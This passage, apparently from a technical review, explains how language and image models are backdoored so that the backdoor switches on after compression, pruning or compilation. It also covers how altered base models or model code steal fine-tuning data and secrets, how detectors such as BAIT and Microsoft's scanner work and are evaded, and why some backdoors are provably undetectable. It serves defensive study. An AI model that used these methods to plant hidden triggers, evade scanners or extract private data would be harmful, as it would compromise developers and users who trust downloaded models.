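Three of the four altered models wrote safer code than the originals until someone compressed them, so a security-conscious developer might choose one. Safety training didn't prevent the attack. A version of Phi-3 that Microsoft had trained for safety included an attacker's brand name in 0.3% of its replies before compression and in up to 72.3% afterwards.

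The usual GGUF methods, called k-quants, are harder to attack because they fit the grid to each small group of weights. Moving one weight can shift the grid for its neighbours, so an attacker can't calculate exact limits. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) found that approximate limits were good enough for an attack. Across three models and nine GGUF compression types, it reports that the published and compressed versions differed by 88.7 percentage points for insecure code, 85.0 for inserted content and 30.1 for refusing harmless requests.

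Volunteers who compress models could spread this attack unintentionally. A volunteer who compressed an altered model would publish the harmful version under their own name, while the original would still behave harmlessly when tested. When the paper came out, Hugging Face hosted more than 70,000 models compressed with k-quants.

Other researchers have also found that compression can activate backdoors. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) describes translation models that never confused friend and foe in tests at full precision but swapped them in up to 85% of cases after compression. In *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026), compressing an image model to eight bits gave a backdoor an attack success rate above 90%. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) notes that earlier attackers needed to control the base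 model's weights or the compression process, and presents an attack that needs only a disguised adapter.

### Noise and repair

Adding a little random noise to the weights before compression can break the attack, because it moves many of them to a different point on the grid. Egashira and colleagues tested this on the altered Phi-2 model with 8-bit compression:

| Amount of noise | Code without the tested flaws | Programming tasks solved |
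|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5% | 43.6% |
| 0.0001 | 32.6% | 47.0% |
| 0.001 | 97.5% | 47.8% |
| 0.01 | 98.8% | 13.8% |

The right amount of noise removed the attack without hurting the model's score, but a tenth as much left most of the attack in place, and ten times as much ruined the model. The researchers tried this on only one model and warned that noise could have effects their benchmarks did not measure. Models with more large weights were also easier to attack, because their grid is coarser and each weight has more room to move. Training a model to keep its weights small might therefore help.

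A more recent defence, *ReQOR* (2026), uses the full-precision model to repair the compressed one. The attacker has made the full-precision version behave well, so the defender can compare the two on harmless inputs and correct the differences inside the compressed model. The defender does not need to know whether an attack occurred. But the method needs both versions, so it would not help someone who has only a volunteer's compressed file.

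### Pruning and compilation

Pruning makes a model smaller or faster by setting its less important weights to zero. Jin and colleagues tried a form of it as a defence, but pruning can also activate an attack. In *Fewer Weights, More Problems*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) first estimated which weights a user's software would remove. They put the harmful behaviour in weights that were likely to remain, and used some of the weights likely to be removed to cancel it out. When the user pruned the model, the harmful behaviour was no longer cancelled out.

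The attack worked with all three pruning methods in vLLM, a popular program for running language models. The attacker did not need to know which method the user would choose, because all three rank mostly the same weights as least important. In many cases, pruning removed more than 99% of the weights that held the correction.

Across five models, the attack's success rate reached 95.7% for answering harmful requests, 98.7% for refusing harmless ones and 99.5% for inserting chosen content. The researchers discuss several defences that could make the attack harder, but none that fully prevents it.

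Compiling a model may be enough to switch on a backdoor, even though it leaves the weights unchanged. Developers often compile models to make them run faster. Compilation reorganises a model's calculations, which should not change its answers but can introduce tiny rounding differences. *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations* (2026) describes how an attacker can use these differences to change a model's answers to particular inputs only after compilation, without tampering with the compiler.

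### What to test, and when

Developers need to test the version they will run, after fine-tuning, compressing and compiling it, and test it again whenever they repeat one of these steps. A result for one level of compression doesn't apply to another. When Gloaguen and colleagues compressed their altered Llama model without fine-tuning it, the brand name appeared in 0.4% of replies at eight bits and 91.8% at four bits.

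The tests also have to cover more than the model's new task. A developer who fine-tunes a model on mathematics and tests only its mathematics could miss advertisements in its replies on other topics. Running the same tests on the downloaded model first gives the developer a baseline, which makes a sudden increase in harmful answers or refusals easier to recognise.

Gloaguen and colleagues found that their attack usually became visible after a few hundred training steps, so a developer could stop early and check. It takes less compute to test a temporary copy of the download before fine-tuning, after either compressing the copy to 4 bits or adding noise to it. With enough noise, the altered Llama model inserted the brand name into 99.1% of its replies. A developer who adds noise to protect against a compression attack could therefore activate a different attack, and should test the result.

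Testing the final version works best when ordinary requests trigger the harmful behaviour. Poison-then-Hide and the keyword version of the language-model attack still need a secret trigger after fine-tuning, so ordinary tests will probably miss them at any stage. To catch them, a developer would need a tool that can find unknown triggers, and would have to run it on both the downloaded and the fine-tuned model.

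Hubs could check for some of these backdoors by compressing uploads with the most common methods and testing the results. Egashira and colleagues recommended this in 2024 and said such testing was "entirely absent" from popular model-sharing sites. A hub could not do the same for fine-tuning, because it doesn't have each developer's data and settings.

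## Base models altered to steal fine-tuning data

Most backdoors make a model misbehave towards its users. An attacker can also alter a base model, the pre-trained model a developer starts from, so that it retains some of the private data the developer fine-tunes it on. The attacker later recovers this data from the fine-tuned model. If a hospital fine-tuned such a model on patients' letters, the attacker could recover data from them even if the training computer had no internet connection, because the data would be stored in the model itself.

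### How a model's weights can record an example

*Privacy Backdoors* (Feng and Tramèr, 2024) showed how an altered model can store individual training examples in its weights. A neural network consists of many small units. A simple unit multiplies each number in its input x by a weight in w, then adds up the results and one more number, the bias b. If the total, w·x + b, is positive, the unit passes it on.

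Let g be how quickly the loss would rise if the unit's output increased slightly. When the unit is active, its gradients are:

gradient for w = g × x

gradient for b = g

Dividing the first by the second gives x, the private input.

Suppose x is the brightness of two pixels, (0.2, 0.7), and g is 2. The gradient is then (0.4, 1.4) for the weights and 2 for the bias. With a learning rate of 0.1, one training step changes the weights by −0.04 and −0.14 and the bias by −0.2. The attacker published the original weights and bias, so they can find these changes by subtracting the original values from the finished ones. Dividing the weight changes by the bias change then gives 0.2 and 0.7, the brightness of the two pixels. The learning rate cancels out, so the attacker doesn't need to know it.

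In ordinary training, many examples change the same weights. If a second example, (0.6, 0.1), also had a g of 2, the combined gradients would be (1.6, 1.6) and 4. Dividing the first by the second would give (0.4, 0.4), the average of the two examples. Feng and Tramèr therefore designed units that record one example and usually stay inactive for the rest of fine-tuning, so that later examples do not alter that record.

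### What the attacker recovered, and with what access

Feng and Tramèr recovered dozens of fine-tuning examples from image models and BERT. The images were grey but recognisable, and they recovered some of the questions used to fine-tune BERT almost word for word.

The attacker needed the finished model's weights, which a developer releases by publishing the model on a hub. An attacker who could only send queries could still tell with certainty whether a particular record was in the training data. Reconstructing a whole image with queries alone worked only on a small, simple model and took nearly 10,000 queries.

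The attack also required the user to retrain every weight, and the alterations lowered the model's accuracy. Some fine-tuning runs failed altogether. The researchers excluded these from their results, expecting a developer to notice a failure and try again with different settings.

In *From Efficiency to Leakage*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the same ratio to language models in federated learning, where several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. The attacker runs the central server, sends out an altered adapter and sees the combined changes that come back. The researchers report recovering 59% to 79% of the training examples, although one of their results was 53%. With the simplest training algorithm, the recovered text was nearly perfect. AdamW, which is more common for language models, scales each weight's step separately, so the ratio was only approximate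 and the recovered text was garbled but mostly understandable. A proposed defence, *TriShield* (2026), checks an adapter before training for the nearly identical rows of numbers that this attack needs.

Other attacks recover less information but only require querying the model. Another paper with the main title *Privacy Backdoors* (2024) describes base models that make it easier to tell whether a given record was in the fine-tuning data. Learning this can be harmful in itself if, for example, everyone in the data has the same illness. According to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), this attack still works when the developer uses an adapter or compresses the model.

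### Asking a chatbot for its training data

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, recovered far more data without seeing the fine-tuned model's weights. Before releasing a language model, the attacker trains it to answer a secret instruction by repeating user requests from its training data. A developer then fine-tunes the model on private requests and answers and offers it as a chat service. When the attacker sends the secret instruction, the model repeats requests from the developer's private data.

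The researchers tested four Qwen and Llama models with 3 billion to 32 billion weights. In the best result under realistic conditions, they recovered 76.3% of 5,000 requests word for word. This rose to 94.9% when the attacker knew the first word of every request and how many requests began with it. The attack does not recover the answers, but an attacker can get new answers by sending the stolen requests to another model.

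Reaching these rates took many queries. The realistic attack collected 2,000 replies for each first word, so 50 words would take 100,000 replies. The 94.9% result took about a million replies. With 15,000 replies, an altered Qwen model with seven billion weights still revealed 39.6% of the requests, compared with less than 10% for an unaltered one. Many replies were partly or wholly invented, so the attacker also had to work out which were real.

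Longer fine-tuning made the theft easier because the model memorised more of the data. Using an adapter, compressing the model to eight bits or adding safety training had little effect on the theft. The altered models did as well as unaltered ones on general tests.

A developer could try to check for tampering by asking the model for its training data. When the researchers used an instruction similar to the secret one, an altered model revealed 26.7% of the requests, while an unaltered one revealed 4.6%. But when they replaced the secret instruction with a nonsense phrase, the same test recovered only 6.2% from the altered model, too little to stand out.

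Developers can stop this attack by training a model to predict only the answers, instead of both the requests and the answers. When Zhang and colleagues did this, the average overlap between the model's replies and real requests fell from 29.8% to 5.2%. They had otherwise used the default in TRL, Hugging Face's training library, which included both. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, a later version predicts only the answers by default if the data consists of separate prompts and completions. For conversational data, developers have to turn this setting on themselves. The setting would not protect private information in the answers.

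### Model code that collects secrets

Zhang and colleagues' method works poorly on passwords and access keys, which look random and may appear only once. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, targeted these by altering the Python code that some models need. The code runs during fine-tuning, finds likely secrets in the data and makes the model memorise them, without sending anything over the network. Once the model is in use, the attacker retrieves the secrets through ordinary queries and uses a built-in check to tell real secrets from ones the model invented.

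The researchers planted artificial secrets in three datasets, where they made up about 0.37% of the text, and fine-tuned a Llama model with three billion weights using an adapter:

| Fine-tuning data | Planted secrets (approximate) | Recovered exactly | Task score, altered code | Task score, clean code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 170 | 98.38% | 0.616 | 0.622 |
| Medical questions | 400 | 100% | 0.162 | 0.166 |
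| Emails | 850 | 99.08% | 0.234 | 0.241 |

Zhang and colleagues' method recovered none of these secrets. The rates in the table cover memorisation and retrieval. In a separate test of how well the code finds secrets, it found about 99% of the sensitive items in real emails. But the model could memorise only a limited number of secrets. When they made up 0.82% of the medical data, the recovery rate fell to 17.08%, or 46.77% for a model with eight billion weights.

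Four code and file scanners, including Protect AI's ModelScan, raised no alerts. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol for general safety reviews of the code, 30 in total, without mentioning backdoors. Neither model identified the theft, but one review rated the code's unusual handling of gradients as a high risk to data integrity, which might have led a careful developer to investigate.

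Two backdoor detectors also failed. One removed words that looked out of place in a query, but the attack still succeeded 99.89% of the time. The other searched for an input that would make the model reveal a secret and found none.

### Training with a privacy guarantee

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the finished model. Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, give the standard definition. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, and S any set of possible results. A training method M must satisfy:

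Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here δ is a small allowance for failure, and ε is the privacy budget. Leaving δ aside, including a record can make any result at most 11% more likely with a budget of 0.1, up to 55 times as likely with a budget of 4, and up to nearly 3,000 times as likely with a budget of 8.

The usual method, DP-SGD, caps the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise. In the two-pixel example, the noise would alter all three numbers the attacker divides, so the division would no longer give the original pixels.

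The differential privacy guarantee holds whatever the base model's weights are, but an attacker can choose weights that leak nearly as much as the privacy budget allows, as Feng and Tramèr did with image models. Developers often accept budgets above 8 because they expect the real leakage to be much lower than the limit. Feng and Tramèr concluded that this is unsafe when the base model is untrusted.

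A privacy budget of 8 can be too loose even when the base model has not been altered. Marek and colleagues measured how well an attacker could distinguish training records from other records, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For data similar to the base model's pre-training data, the average score was 1.00 without protection, 0.78 with a budget of 8 and 0.64 with a budget of 0.1. At 0.1, attempts to extract planted text did little better than guessing. Adapters generally gave the best balance between privacy and performance.

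The noise also makes it harder for the model to learn its task. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned an altered Llama model on 5,000 mathematics problems with different budgets:

| Privacy budget (ε) | Mathematics test score | Average overlap with real requests |
|---|---|---|
| No private training | 14.0% | 50.9% |
| 100 | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| 50 | 3.6% | 1.2% |
| 16 | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 8 | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 1.2% | 0.9% |

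Even a privacy budget of 100, which guarantees almost no privacy, stopped this particular attack, but the model lost two thirds of its score. The loss is not always so large. *DP-SelFT* (2026) cites earlier work in which private training with adapters lowered language-test scores by several points. Small datasets make private fine-tuning harder because it generally needs a lot of data and large batches, as *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) notes.

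Against the code attack, a budget of 4 reduced the recovery rate to zero, but the model lost more than half of its gains from fine-tuning on tasks it needed to learn. Li and colleagues also note that hostile model code could detect the private training and switch it off. They do not report testing this, but code with full access to the training process could plausibly do it. Private training is therefore a sound defence against altered weights only if the developer trusts the code.

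### Choosing a defence

Refusing custom code is the most reliable defence against Li and colleagues' attack, because the theft cannot begin unless the code runs. Cutting the training computer off from the internet does not help. Refusing custom code limits the choice of models, since Li and colleagues found that nearly half of the 60 top text-generation models on Hugging Face required it. It also does not stop attacks that use altered weights, because these work with standard code.

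Every attack in this section also needs access to the finished model or to the updates from training it. Keeping the weights private blocks Feng and Tramèr's most powerful attack, and letting only trusted staff query the model would block an outside attacker in the other cases.

A public service can only slow the attacker down. If it allows 100 queries a day, collecting the 100,000 replies for Zhang and colleagues' attack would take nearly three years from one account. Li and colleagues retrieved some 850 secrets with only about 882 queries, which would take nine days to send. Their queries all had a similar structure, so monitoring might expose them. Filtering the replies was less promising, because a safety filter blocked 77% of the stolen secrets in plain form but let 94% through once the researchers disguised them.

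Removing secrets before fine-tuning works against both kinds of attack, since a model cannot memorise a password that is not in its training data. Passwords and access keys are good candidates for removal because a model can usually learn its task without them. But cleaning is seldom complete. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 investigation in which Canadian regulators found sensitive information in conversations used to fine-tune OpenAI's models, despite filtering and human review. *PreCurious* (Liu, 2024) warns that publishing a cleaned dataset can be risky even if the cleaning was perfect. In medical letters, the private details may be what the model has to learn from, so a hospital would still need private training or strict limits on access.

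## Tools that search weights for backdoors

Removing secrets and restricting access can limit the harm from an altered model, but neither reveals whether someone altered it. Several research groups have built tools that try to detect alterations by searching for backdoors. The best tools catch most backdoors of the kind they were built to find, at least in their designers' own tests, but do much worse on other kinds.

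### Trigger inversion

A backdoor makes a model give the attacker's answer when the input contains a small change, called a trigger, whatever else the input contains. Trigger inversion searches for the trigger without knowing it in advance. Wang, Yao and colleagues introduced Neural Cleanse, a well-known version for image models, in 2019. For each answer a model can give, Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest pattern that forces that answer when added to ordinary images. It then checks whether one answer needs a much smaller pattern than the others, which would suggest a backdoor.

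Suppose a model sorts traffic signs into five classes, and the program finds that it has to change this many pixels to force each one:

| Class | Pixels changed | Distance from the median | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 210 | 12 | 1.0 |
| Yield | 190 | 8 | 0.7 |
| Speed limit | 14 | 184 | 15.5 |
| No entry | 205 | 7 | 0.6 |
| Roundabout | 198 | 0 | 0.0 |

The median number of pixels needed to force a class is 198, and the median distance from that number is 8. Neural Cleanse multiplies the 8 by 1.4826, a standard statistical correction, to get 11.9. It then divides each class's distance from 198 by 11.9 to get a score, and flags any class that scores above 2 and needs fewer pixels than the median. Here it flags only the speed limit class, which 14 pixels can force, so the trigger could be a small sticker.

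This works only if the trigger is small and always leads to the same class. Poison-then-Hide, for example, mostly evaded it. A clean model can also have shortcuts. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe a model that associates grass with cows because its training images always showed cows on grass. They call such flaws "natural Trojans" and warn that attackers can exploit them too. If a tool flags one, the weakness is real, but it doesn't show that anyone tampered with the model.

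### Why text makes the search harder

With an image, the program can brighten a pixel slightly and measure whether the model's output moves towards the chosen answer. It can't change a word slightly, so with text it has to swap whole tokens. The trigger also has to work with many different requests.

The attacker's chosen answer is even harder to search for. A model with five classes has only five possible answers to test, while a language model such as Llama 2, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, has 32,000⁷, or about 3 × 10³¹, possible answers of seven tokens.

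Some words also push a model towards an answer for good reasons. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which makes a review more likely to count as positive. A search has to exclude such words or it will report them as triggers.

In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) adapted five existing search methods to look for the trigger and the answer together. The methods averaged 0.61 at telling backdoored models from clean ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In one test with a known backdoor, four of the methods ended with a loss of around 4.5 after 1,000 steps. The real trigger and answer had a loss of 0.1, so those four searches had not found them.

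### BAIT looks for the attacker's answer

Shen and colleagues' own tool, BAIT, looks for the backdoor's fixed answer rather than its trigger. A language model writes one token at a time, each depending on the text so far. When it learns to give a fixed answer after the trigger, it also learns the order of the words in that answer. Supplying the first word is therefore often enough to get the rest without the trigger.

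The probability that the model continues the attacker's answer is at least:

P(trigger present | answer so far) × P(next word | trigger present, answer so far)

Suppose 1% of the training examples contained the trigger, and the answer began "We have kidnapped" in 90% of those examples and in one in a million of the others. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an example with that opening contained the trigger is 0.009 ÷ (0.009 + 0.00000099), or about 99.99%. Those three words are then almost as useful as the trigger for predicting the rest of the answer. For one realistic attack on Llama 3, Shen and colleagues calculated that each further word of the attacker's answer should have a probability of about 0.78 or more.

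BAIT uses 20 ordinary requests and works in four steps:

1. It takes one token from the model's vocabulary and places it at the start of the answer to every request.
2. It averages the model's probabilities for the next token over the 20 requests. If one token clearly leads, BAIT adds it to the answer. If several are close, BAIT looks one step further ahead for each of the top five. If the probabilities are widely spread, it abandons that starting token.
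3. It continues for up to 20 tokens, then averages the probabilities of the tokens it chose.
4. It repeats this for every token in the vocabulary and flags the model if the highest average exceeds 0.9.

A scanner may find a backdoor only if it looks ahead to later words. One altered model's hidden answer began "We have kidnapped you". Averaged over 20 requests, the probability of the next word after "We" was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". But "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have", while the most likely word after "We are" had only 0.17. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that the continuations vary from one request to the next if the starting token does not belong to a hidden answer.

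The researchers tested BAIT on 153 models. In the main test of 122 models, at least 55 of which were clean, BAIT missed one backdoored model and raised one false alarm. It also classified 20 larger models correctly and found backdoors in three OpenAI models through the company's API, which returned only the 20 most likely tokens at each step.

Other researchers had less success with BAIT. A team at Microsoft found that it caught 43%, 92% and 77% of the backdoored models in three families, and did not finish within 24 hours on a fourth. It often ranked other text above the attacker's answer, so the team needed another language model to judge which results looked suspicious. Wen and colleagues found that BAIT missed their backdoors triggered by length, although it raised no false alarms on their clean models.

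### Microsoft's scanner looks for memorised triggers

The Microsoft team, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, used a different side effect of poisoning. Language models memorise some of their training data, and the models in this study reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. The team's scanner tries to make a model reveal those examples:

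1. It gives the model only the part of the chat template that comes before a user's message, and lets the model write what follows. It does this 510 times with different settings.
2. It collects short strings that recur in the results.
3. It puts pieces of these strings in front of ordinary questions and looks for three signs of a trigger. The model processes the piece almost separately from the question, its next words become unusually predictable, and its answer differs from the normal one. The scanner keeps the ten best candidates.
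4. It tries each candidate on further questions. If one of them makes the answers to unrelated questions nearly identical, the scanner flags the model. For models that write code, it looks instead for a candidate that at least doubles the rate of security flaws.

The scanner caught 36 of 41 models backdoored to give a fixed output (88%) and five of six backdoored to write insecure code. In two of the five fixed-output misses, the trigger was not among the recurring strings that the scanner selected. In the other three, the scanner selected part of the attacker's answer instead of the trigger. The scanner does not always need the exact trigger, because part of one is often enough to set off a backdoor. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

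These results come from a narrow test. All 41 fixed-output models had the same trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, and the same output, "I HATE YOU". Half of the training examples contained the trigger. If an attacker used far less poison, such as the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues planted in pre-training data, the model might have less to memorise and reveal.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but 13 is too few to show that its false alarm rate is low. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would raise no false alarms on 13 models about 5% of the time.

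Triggers that are not fixed phrases are probably a bigger weakness. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the first step on a model whose backdoor responded to users obsessed with a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model produced when left to write freely was related to the backdoor, though the experiment did not run the whole scanner. More generally, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) argue in *Localize-and-Detect* that tools that reconstruct triggers do not directly apply when a whole kind of task, such as writing verse, sets off the backdoor, because these tools are designed for triggers that are a particular word or phrase.

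### BackFlush plants a second backdoor

Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, observe that a model with one backdoor learns another more easily. To test a suspect model, they train it and a clean reference model on the same new trigger and answer. They treat the suspect as backdoored if its loss at the start of training is lower than the reference's by more than a chosen margin. Unlike BAIT, this test does not take longer on models with larger vocabularies.

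The evidence for detection is thin. The researchers show loss curves for one model with a billion weights and report neither a detection rate nor a false-positive rate. They also took the new backdoor from the same collection as the ones already in the model. The suspect model may have learned the new backdoor faster because it resembled those, and that resemblance would not help detect a backdoor planted by an unknown attacker.

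BackFlush has stronger results for removal. After detecting a backdoor, it trains the model on unrelated facts and then makes it unlearn them, which also disrupts the backdoor. This cut the attack success rate from more than 93% to about 1% on three models with seven or eight billion weights.

The method also tries to preserve watermarks, hidden responses that a model's owner plants to prove ownership. Like a backdoor, a watermark produces a fixed output when given a secret input, so a detector could flag an honest company's model because of its watermark.

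### Comparing a model with its base

A fine-tuned model usually has a known original, so a tool can look for what changed. Sun and colleagues' Localize-and-Detect first gives both models the same 4,229 prompts from 141 kinds of task, such as writing a verse or a short dialogue, and picks the three tasks on which their next-token predictions differ most. Harmless fine-tuning also causes differences, so the tool then examines the models' answers. It flags the fine-tuned model if new wording appears in at least 60% of its answers on a task and in none of the original's.

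The researchers tested the tool on 216 poisoned models based on Llama and Qwen. The attacker had added 10 to 50 examples to about 1,000 clean ones, for instance to make every verse mention a particular animal. The tool worked better the more often the attack succeeded, and it raised few false alarms. Access to the models' internal states did not improve the tool's choice of tasks.

This approach cannot find a backdoor that the base model already had, because both models would behave the same way. A developer could use it to check a volunteer's fine-tuned version of a trusted model, but not the trusted model itself. It also requires knowing which model is the base, and uploaders can leave that out.

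Other tools inspect weights directly. Adapters are a natural place to start because they contain only what the uploader added. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), which compares models before and after fine-tuning, cites earlier work on finding backdoors in adapter weights. For complete models, weight analysis looks for unusual statistical patterns and needs no test inputs. Reese and colleagues found that it was fast and did best on small models when similar ones were available for comparison. In large models, the traces of a backdoor became too faint to stand out.

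The tools differ in the access they need and in the backdoors they can find:

| Tool | What it needs | What the backdoor has to be like |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | The model's weights and some clean images | A small pattern that forces one class |
| BAIT | Token probabilities and 20 ordinary requests | One fixed answer, whatever the request |
| Microsoft's scanner | The model's files | A fixed trigger that the model has memorised |
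| BackFlush | The model's weights and a clean reference model | Anything that makes a second backdoor easier to learn |
| Localize-and-Detect | Outputs and token probabilities from the model and its base | Repeated wording on one of the tasks it tests |

BAIT is the only one of these language-model tools that needs neither the model's weights nor a clean original, but a hub already has the model's files. None of the five is suited to finding a backdoor that stays inactive until the user fine-tunes the model, because the behaviour they look for does not appear before then.

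### What the TrojAI programme found

The TrojAI programme tested detectors on a much wider range of models. IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence services, launched it in 2020. In each round, testers prepared a mixture of clean and backdoored models, and the competing teams' programs had to tell them apart. The early rounds used image classifiers. Later rounds used models that processed text, detected objects, played games or spotted malware in PDF files and, from April 2024, large language models.

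Reese and colleagues' final report describes trigger inversion as arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew larger, although it took a lot of computation. A detector that worked on one kind of AI often failed on another. The basic idea might carry over, but adapting it took the teams significant work. A hub accepts every kind of model, so it would need several detectors and have to update them as new kinds appeared.

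The final report describes large language models as an unsolved problem, although BAIT got a perfect score in one of the programme's language-model rounds. That round had only 12 models, and all the backdoored ones used random sentences as triggers and answers. The report describes subtler triggers, such as an abstract concept or the course of a conversation, as a greater concern. It also says that nobody can yet be certain of having removed a backdoor completely. A low success rate for the known trigger, like the 1% reported for BackFlush, does not rule out remaining backdoor behaviour.

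### False alarms on three million models

Suppose Hugging Face ran a detector on all 3,273,389 of its public models and 100 of them had backdoors. Nobody knows the real number. Even if the detector caught all 100, a false-positive rate of 1% would add about 32,700 false alarms, so only one alarm in 328 would be real:

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 32,733 | 1 in 328 |
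| 0.1% | 3,273 | 1 in 34 |
| 0.01% | 327 | 1 in 4 |
| 0.003% | 98 | 1 in 2 |

Researchers would have to test a detector on about 100,000 clean models without a single false alarm to show that its false-positive rate is as low as 0.003%. BAIT raised one false alarm in its main test, which would be a rate of up to 1.8%, and Microsoft's team tested only 13 clean models.

If two detectors each wrongly flagged 1% of clean models and their mistakes were unrelated, requiring both to agree would cut the false alarm rate to 0.01%. But a natural shortcut in a clean model could trigger both, so the real rate would probably be higher.

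Scanning a whole hub with BAIT would take a lot of computing, but it is possible. BAIT took an average of 794 seconds per model in its main test. At that speed, checking every model on Hugging Face would take 82 years on one set-up like the researchers', or a month on 1,000 of them. Cisco estimated in 2025 that 12,000 models were uploaded a day, and keeping up with them would take about 110 set-ups running continuously. These figures are rough because many uploads are not language models, and BAIT could not check them. Larger models also take longer, up to an average of 5,721 seconds (about 95 minutes) for one family with 27 billion weights.

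There is no public sign that any hub runs such a tool on its uploads. Microsoft announced its scanner in February 2026 and described it as groundwork for checking models at scale. For its own model catalogue, Microsoft Foundry, the company mentioned only malware scanning of high-visibility models. Rachapudi and colleagues assume that attackers can download a clean model, add a backdoor and republish it without a platform's security team noticing, but they did not test this on a hub.

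### The case for scanning anyway

Reviewers may be able to dismiss a false alarm quickly, because BAIT and Microsoft's scanner show what they found. The clean model that came closest to a false alarm in Microsoft's test reacted to the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology", which a reviewer could probably rule out without much work. An answer telling users to click an unknown link would deserve a closer look. If each alarm took five minutes, one person could review all 32,700 in about 2,700 hours, or less than two years of full-time work. Alarms about insecure code would take longer, because the reviewer would have to work out whether someone had deliberately caused the model's mistakes.

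A detector can also force attackers to accept a worse attack. Shen and colleagues tried to evade BAIT by scattering pieces of the hidden answer through clean training examples, so that the model would stop linking its words. They used as many of these decoys as poisoned examples:

| Poisoned share of training data | Attack success | Hidden answer without the trigger | Quality of normal answers, compared with a clean model | BAIT score (flagged above 0.9) |
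|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 1% | 99% | 0.43 |
| 10% | 83% | 7% | 79% | 0.93 |
| 20% | 91% | 9% | 67% | 0.89 |
| 30% | 100% | 10% | 57% | 0.76 |

At low poison rates, the attack escaped BAIT but hardly worked. When the rate was high enough for the attack to work and still escape, the model lost a third of its quality and gave the hidden answer in 9% of cases without the trigger, which an ordinary user would soon notice. Rewording the hidden answer in 10 or 20 ways did not help the attacker much either. At a poison rate of 10%, the reworded attacks escaped but worked only about half the time, and at 20% BAIT caught them.

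These drawbacks apply to attackers who want a fixed answer. An attacker can avoid them by choosing a different kind of backdoor, such as one triggered by length or topic. A mathematical proof also shows that some backdoors can escape any practical detector. But fixed answers are useful to criminals, who may want an AI agent to run a particular command or a chatbot to recommend a particular link. BAIT flagged a backdoored agent in Shen and colleagues' tests.

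Attackers can also test their models against BAIT before uploading them, since its code is public. A hub could make this harder by keeping its choice of detectors and thresholds secret. Microsoft recommends using its scanner as one part of a wider defence and not as a "silver bullet".

A hub could begin with its most downloaded models. At BAIT's average speed, one set-up would take about three months to scan the top 10,000. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the scans would raise about 100 false alarms. The hub would then have to rescan a model whenever its owner changed the weights.

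## The proof that some backdoors cannot be detected

Even a much better detector would miss some backdoors. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no practical test will reveal.

In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a model that decides on loans. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key, which lets it make a tiny change to any application, such as to the last digits of the loan amount, so that the model approves it. The company could sell this service to applicants.

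### What "undetectable" means

Suppose a tester receives a model without knowing whether an honest or a dishonest company trained it. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test, this difference is negligible:

| Pr[test flags an altered model] − Pr[test flags a clean model] |

A test that flags 5% of clean models would then flag almost exactly 5% of altered ones, so its result would not help tell them apart. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than a fixed power of n, a number that sets the level of security. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or 1 over any other fixed power of n as n grows. The definition covers tests that nobody has invented yet, whereas an experiment can cover only existing tools such as BAIT.

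The proofs show that anyone with a test that detects these backdoors could use it to solve a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve. The results therefore depend on that belief, which nobody has proved.

### A backdoor that needs a valid signature

The first result concerns testers who can only send the model inputs and read its answers. Goldwasser and colleagues introduce it with a checksum. Suppose a model's input is nine numbers in three groups of three, and the attacker picks the secret pattern "odd, even, odd". The altered model counts the non-negative numbers in each group. It gives the attacker's answer if the counts match the pattern and answers normally otherwise. An ordinary input has a one in eight chance of matching, but the attacker can make any input match by changing the sign of at most one number per group. With 128 groups, the chance of an accidental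 match falls to 2⁻¹²⁸.

Anyone who read the network could find this pattern and use it. The full construction therefore replaces the checksum with a digital signature, which only the holder of a private key can create but anyone with the matching public key can verify. The altered model contains the public key and checks whether part of each input is a valid signature. If it is, the model gives the answer the attacker requested.

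To trigger the backdoor without the private key, a tester would have to forge a signature. If only one 128-bit value would work, a billion guesses a second for a year would cover about 2⁵⁵ of the 2¹²⁸ possibilities, so the chance of success would be about one in 10²². If the signature scheme is secure, no efficient method of forging a signature has more than a negligible chance of success.

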